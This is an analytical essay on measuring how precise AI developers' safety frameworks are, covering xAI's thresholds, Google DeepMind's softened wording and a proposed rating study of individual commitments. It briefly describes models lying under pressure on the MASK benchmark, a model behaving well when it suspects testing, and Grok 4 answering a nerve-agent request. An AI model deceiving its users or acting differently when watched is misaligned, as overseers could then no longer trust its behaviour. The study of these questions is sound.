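The counting rule determines whether xAI added or removed thresholds in the earlier change, from the draft to the August version. The draft gave each limit as a letter with an example beside it, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)", and xAI said it would choose the real limits for misuse later. The number of thresholds rose from zero to two in August if examples don't count, but fell from eleven to two if they do. Stelling and colleagues treated the examples as thresholds and wrote that xAI had removed them. Either rule is defensible, but researchers need to choose one before they see which developer it favours.

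### Changes that the tallies miss

The counts would have been much less useful for Google DeepMind's framework. Stelling and colleagues list five ways in which it became weaker or less specific between versions 2.0 and 3.0, and the counts would have detected at most one.

In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's policy, a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". This makes the threshold harder to apply, but the 2x was never counted because it was an example. Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". That change might have affected the specificity score, because the councils are organisations, but it would not have affected the tallies.

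A third change replaced "will" with "may". Google DeepMind had written that it would update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptable, through further testing and revised threat models. In version 3.0, it may update them if it considers this necessary. The old promise contained no number, named test or deadline, so removing it doesn't change the counts of names, numbers or dates. A separate count of firm promises would detect the change.

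A deletion also does not prove that a developer has become less careful. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can simplify its public text while strengthening its internal practices, or drop a commitment because it turned out to be a poor one. Outsiders can judge this better when the developer explains the change, as Anthropic did at length when it removed its promise to pause development unilaterally in version 3 of its policy. That removal would have changed the tallies only if the promise had been tied to a number.

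### An exact limit on a doubtful test

MASK compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. In one test, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model also answers a neutral version without the marketing role. If its two answers differ, the result counts as a lie.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a September 2025 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk xAI was using it to manage, which is people losing control of an AI system. A model that makes false claims about mammoths to please the zoo is following instructions too eagerly. A model that pursues its own goals and behaves well when it suspects a test is a greater worry, and it could get a perfect score on MASK.

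The post also calls the limit far too high. The limit is even looser than it looks, because evasive answers and refusals don't count as lies. An earlier model, Grok 2, lied in 63 percent of cases and was honest in only 14 percent. If it had replaced some of those lies with evasions and lied in 49 percent, it would have met the limit without being honest any more often.

Yet the limit was precise, and an outsider caught xAI exceeding it. About a week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, according to its model card (also called a system card).

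xAI argued in the model card that the score was not a serious concern, because the model was meant for coding and xAI didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It also said that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, its main model at the time. These are reasonable points about the risk, but, as the post replies, the sentence setting the limit made no exception for weaker models or for coding. In a later copy of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* on Substack, the author reports that xAI had not replied and that no one had disagreed.

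Other assessments were more favourable to xAI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits xAI with a meaningful step towards a structured framework with quantitative thresholds, although the framework covered few risks and didn't explain how exceeding a threshold would lead to safeguards. Stelling and colleagues praised xAI for describing the steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, which no other developer had done in its framework.

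For MASK, then, the count did track precision. The number let outsiders check one test result, and without it nobody could have shown that xAI had exceeded its own limit. But xAI's larger aim was to reduce the risk of losing control of its models, and a MASK score could not show outsiders whether xAI was achieving that.

### Limits that outsiders can't apply

xAI's other limit, an answer rate below 1 in 20, looks more relevant to the danger, since it concerns help with biological and chemical weapons. But it is much harder to check. xAI wrote the questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and used them as an internal benchmark. An outsider can't run the test without them. The framework also doesn't specify whether the limit applies when users try to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards.

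AI Lab Watch found that, after xAI announced its safeguards, Grok 4 still answered a direct request for instructions on making a nerve agent. That is worrying, but it doesn't show that xAI broke its limit, because a model could answer that request and still refuse more than 95 percent of the questions on xAI's list. xAI also didn't say whether Grok Code Fast 1 had met this limit.

Both of xAI's limits count as numeric thresholds under the rules, but an outsider could apply only one. A better tally would report how many thresholds are tied to a test that outsiders can run, which is one for the August and December versions.

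Some limits are out of date when they are published. xAI's draft listed reference scores beside its example limits, and models had already exceeded four of the six limits on dangerous knowledge and skills.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Example limit | Score models had reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Practical virology | 15% | 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous biology | 65% | 82.2% |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 30% | 35% |
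| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 50% | 55.3% |

A limit that ordinary models already exceed can't identify the first dangerous model. The draft could also be read as applying the limits to a model with its safeguards switched on. A low score would then mean that the model refuses to answer, not that it lacks the knowledge. The same model could pass under one reading and fail under the other, so the limits would have been imprecise even though they were exact percentages.

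When xAI finished the framework in August, it dropped the limits on these benchmarks but still named VCT, WMDP and Cybench. All three still count in the evaluation tally, and an outsider could run them and get a score, but no score would have broken a commitment.

### Escape clauses and promises without numbers

In the December version, several pages after setting its limits, xAI adds that "the expected benefits of model deployment may outweigh the risks" that a benchmark identifies. Its example is a model whose strong hacking skills would help defenders more than attackers. This is a sensible reason to release a model to selected users. But xAI itself decides when the benefits are large enough, so it could release a model that exceeds a limit and deny having broken its policy.

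The tallies include only firm wording, and the sentences that state xAI's limits are firm. Someone who counts sentence by sentence would therefore miss the exception to those limits. They have to read the whole document and mark each limit that a later clause can override.

"May" can also make it unclear whether a developer promised anything. Stelling and colleagues write that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing to share evaluation results. But xAI's draft framework, the only one it had published at the time, lists benchmark results among the things xAI "may publish". The draft also says it would apply to future models not yet in development. Experts read the passage as a commitment that xAI had broken, but xAI could say it never made one.

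A promise can also be precise without a number. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, in ways that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. One former employee with a copy of such an agreement could show that Anthropic had broken this promise. The promise adds nothing to any of the three counts, while Anthropic's 30-day deadline, which outsiders can't check, adds one.

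A firmly worded commitment can still be imprecise. In the June 2026 version of its safety policy, xAI says it "will only proceed" with a model if its risks are "determined to be acceptable". The sentence does not use "may", but xAI determines what is acceptable, so only xAI could say whether it had broken the promise.

### What expert grades measure

Expert grades are the obvious standard for judging a count because experts can take escape clauses and weak tests into account, but the grades published so far cover much more than precision. Stelling and colleagues scored each developer from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall grades ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

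One criterion is whether developers define their risk thresholds with numbers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Magic got the highest grade, 25 percent. xAI got 10 percent, perhaps because its limits concern how a model behaves rather than what it can do. Another criterion is whether developers set numeric limits on how well safeguards must work, such as a maximum success rate for users who try to get round them. Stelling and colleagues write that no developer sets one. Yet xAI's answer rate of less than 1 in 20 seems to be such a limit, so a simple count may have included a figure that the experts discounted.

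The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. Only one of the four indicators in that area covers whether a company has "concrete, measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses". The table shows the index's grades alongside those of Stelling and colleagues for the five developers that both assessed. The last column covers Stelling and colleagues' criteria on how developers define acceptable risk and turn it into thresholds.

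| Developer | Safety frameworks, Future of Life Institute | Overall, Stelling and colleagues | Risk analysis, Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | C- | 21% | 27% |
| xAI | D | 16% | 21% |

The first two columns of grades rank the developers in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.9. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, and its own panel did only the scoring. The correlation between the first and last columns is 0.11. Five developers are too few for either figure to be reliable, but a framework can get a good overall grade without having good thresholds.

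xAI's grade also shows how far a count can be from expert opinion. The panel's evidence ran to 3 June 2026, when the December version was still in force. That version named five benchmarks and had two numeric limits. Anthropic's current policy names no capability tests in its main text, yet Anthropic got a B- and xAI a D. The index explains that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach to a decision about release, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

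It is hard to know how closely the experts agree. The Future of Life Institute averages the grades of its seven reviewers and keeps the individual grades confidential. Reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator, and not all grade every area. At SaferAI, one researcher proposed most of the grades, another proposed those on governance, and two more reviewed them all until few disagreements remained. This probably made the grades more consistent, but it doesn't show how often two people working separately would choose the same grade.

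Organisations rate some developers differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, but they report that AI Lab Watch had given Meta only 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. They attribute the difference to scope, because they graded only the frameworks, while AI Lab Watch also considered things like safety research. METR avoids this problem by comparing what the policies contain without grading them, but this means its comparison can't serve as a standard of precision.

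### Twelve frameworks are too few

Suppose researchers did get good expert ratings of precision for all twelve frameworks and compared them with a count. If the correlation were 0.51, as it was between the specificity score and the students' grades, the result would still be almost useless. The standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation *r* from *n* documents is to convert it to a quantity *z* whose error is easier to calculate:

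$$z=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For a correlation of 0.51, *z* is 0.563. With 12 documents, the standard error is 1/3, so the 95 percent interval for *z* is 0.563 ± 0.653. Converting back gives a correlation between −0.09 and 0.84, so the count might track precision very closely or not at all.

Across the twelve developers, the published grades for numeric thresholds have a correlation of 0.53 with the overall grades from Stelling and colleagues. A positive correlation would support counting numbers, but the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.84, which includes zero. The grades for numeric thresholds also take only three values (0, 10 and 25 percent), so they barely distinguish the developers.

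Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real relation. If the true correlation is 0.51, they need

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{0.563}\right)^2+3\approx 28$$

documents. With 12, the chance is only about 40 percent. Stelling and colleagues list six other companies that promised a framework at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 but had not published one. Even if all six did, there would be only 18. Adding old versions wouldn't solve the problem, because they are not independent. xAI's August and December versions share most of their text, so counting both adds little information.

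### Rating one commitment at a time

A better test would use individual commitments, since each framework contains many and some may be more precise than others. Researchers could draw 25 commitments at random from each of the twelve frameworks, or 300 in total. Very short frameworks might not have 25, in which case longer ones could make up the difference. Three experts would rate the precision of each commitment without seeing the counts. At two minutes per rating, they would need about 30 hours in total.

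Commitments from the same developer tend to resemble each other, so 300 of them contain less information than 300 unrelated ones. A common correction is

$$\text{effective sample}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the total number of commitments, *m* is the number per developer and *ρ* is how similar the ratings within one developer's framework are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical ratings. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 300 commitments are worth about 88 independent ones. If it is 0.3, they are worth about 37, which is still more than the 28 needed.

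The raters should judge whether an outsider could tell if the developer broke the commitment. They could choose between "no", "only after a leak or an inspection", "yes, with some work" and "yes, easily". They should also write down what evidence would reveal the breach. If a rater can't name any, the commitment probably seemed checkable only because it contained a number.

Raters should not know which developer wrote the text, so the researchers would replace names such as "Grok" with "the model". Otherwise, the developer's reputation or personal ties could affect the ratings. For example, SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and ranked G42 third in its grading. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but blind rating would remove doubt about whether the tie affected the grade. Some raters might still recognise a well-known passage, and the researchers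 could ask them to report when they do.

Raters should see each commitment with any definition or escape clause that affects it, even one from a different page. Without the clause about benefits outweighing risks, a rater would judge xAI's limits firmer than they were. The instructions also need examples of precise promises without numbers and of numbers that nobody outside the company can check. Otherwise the examples could steer raters towards the counting rule, as the examples probably did in the test with accounting students.

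The researchers could also include altered commitments. One rater might see xAI's limit on MASK as written, another might see it with the number replaced by "a low dishonesty rate", and a third might see the original with "may" added. Because each altered version changes only one thing, differences between the ratings would show how much the number and the firm wording each contribute to precision. Each rater should see only one version of a sentence, or they would guess the purpose.

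A different team would apply the counting rules to the same 300 commitments. A language model could help find commitments in the frameworks, but people should check its list, because Boustanifar and Mansouri found so little agreement between models on a counting task. Researchers would first report how often the raters agree, because no count can match ratings that are mostly noise. They could then compare counted commitments with uncounted ones, separately for thresholds, evaluations and deadlines.

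The counts could track precision for one kind of commitment but not for another. For example, a yearly public report and a yearly internal review both count as deadlines, but only the report is easy to check. If outsiders could check only half of the deadlines, the rule should count a deadline only when it requires the developer to publish something by that date. Publishing the scores would also encourage developers to pad their policies, since a yearly review is far easier to add than a limit on what they may release.

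Over time, researchers could compare the ratings with the breaches that outsiders find. For example, xAI said in its February 2025 draft that it planned to release an updated version within three months, but it took six. The AI Lab Watch post pointed out this delay as well as the MASK score. If the breaches that outsiders report mostly involve commitments that the experts rated as easy to check, the ratings are measuring precision. Unreported breaches would remain a problem, because when no breach is known, the developer may have kept the commitment or nobody may have been able to check it.
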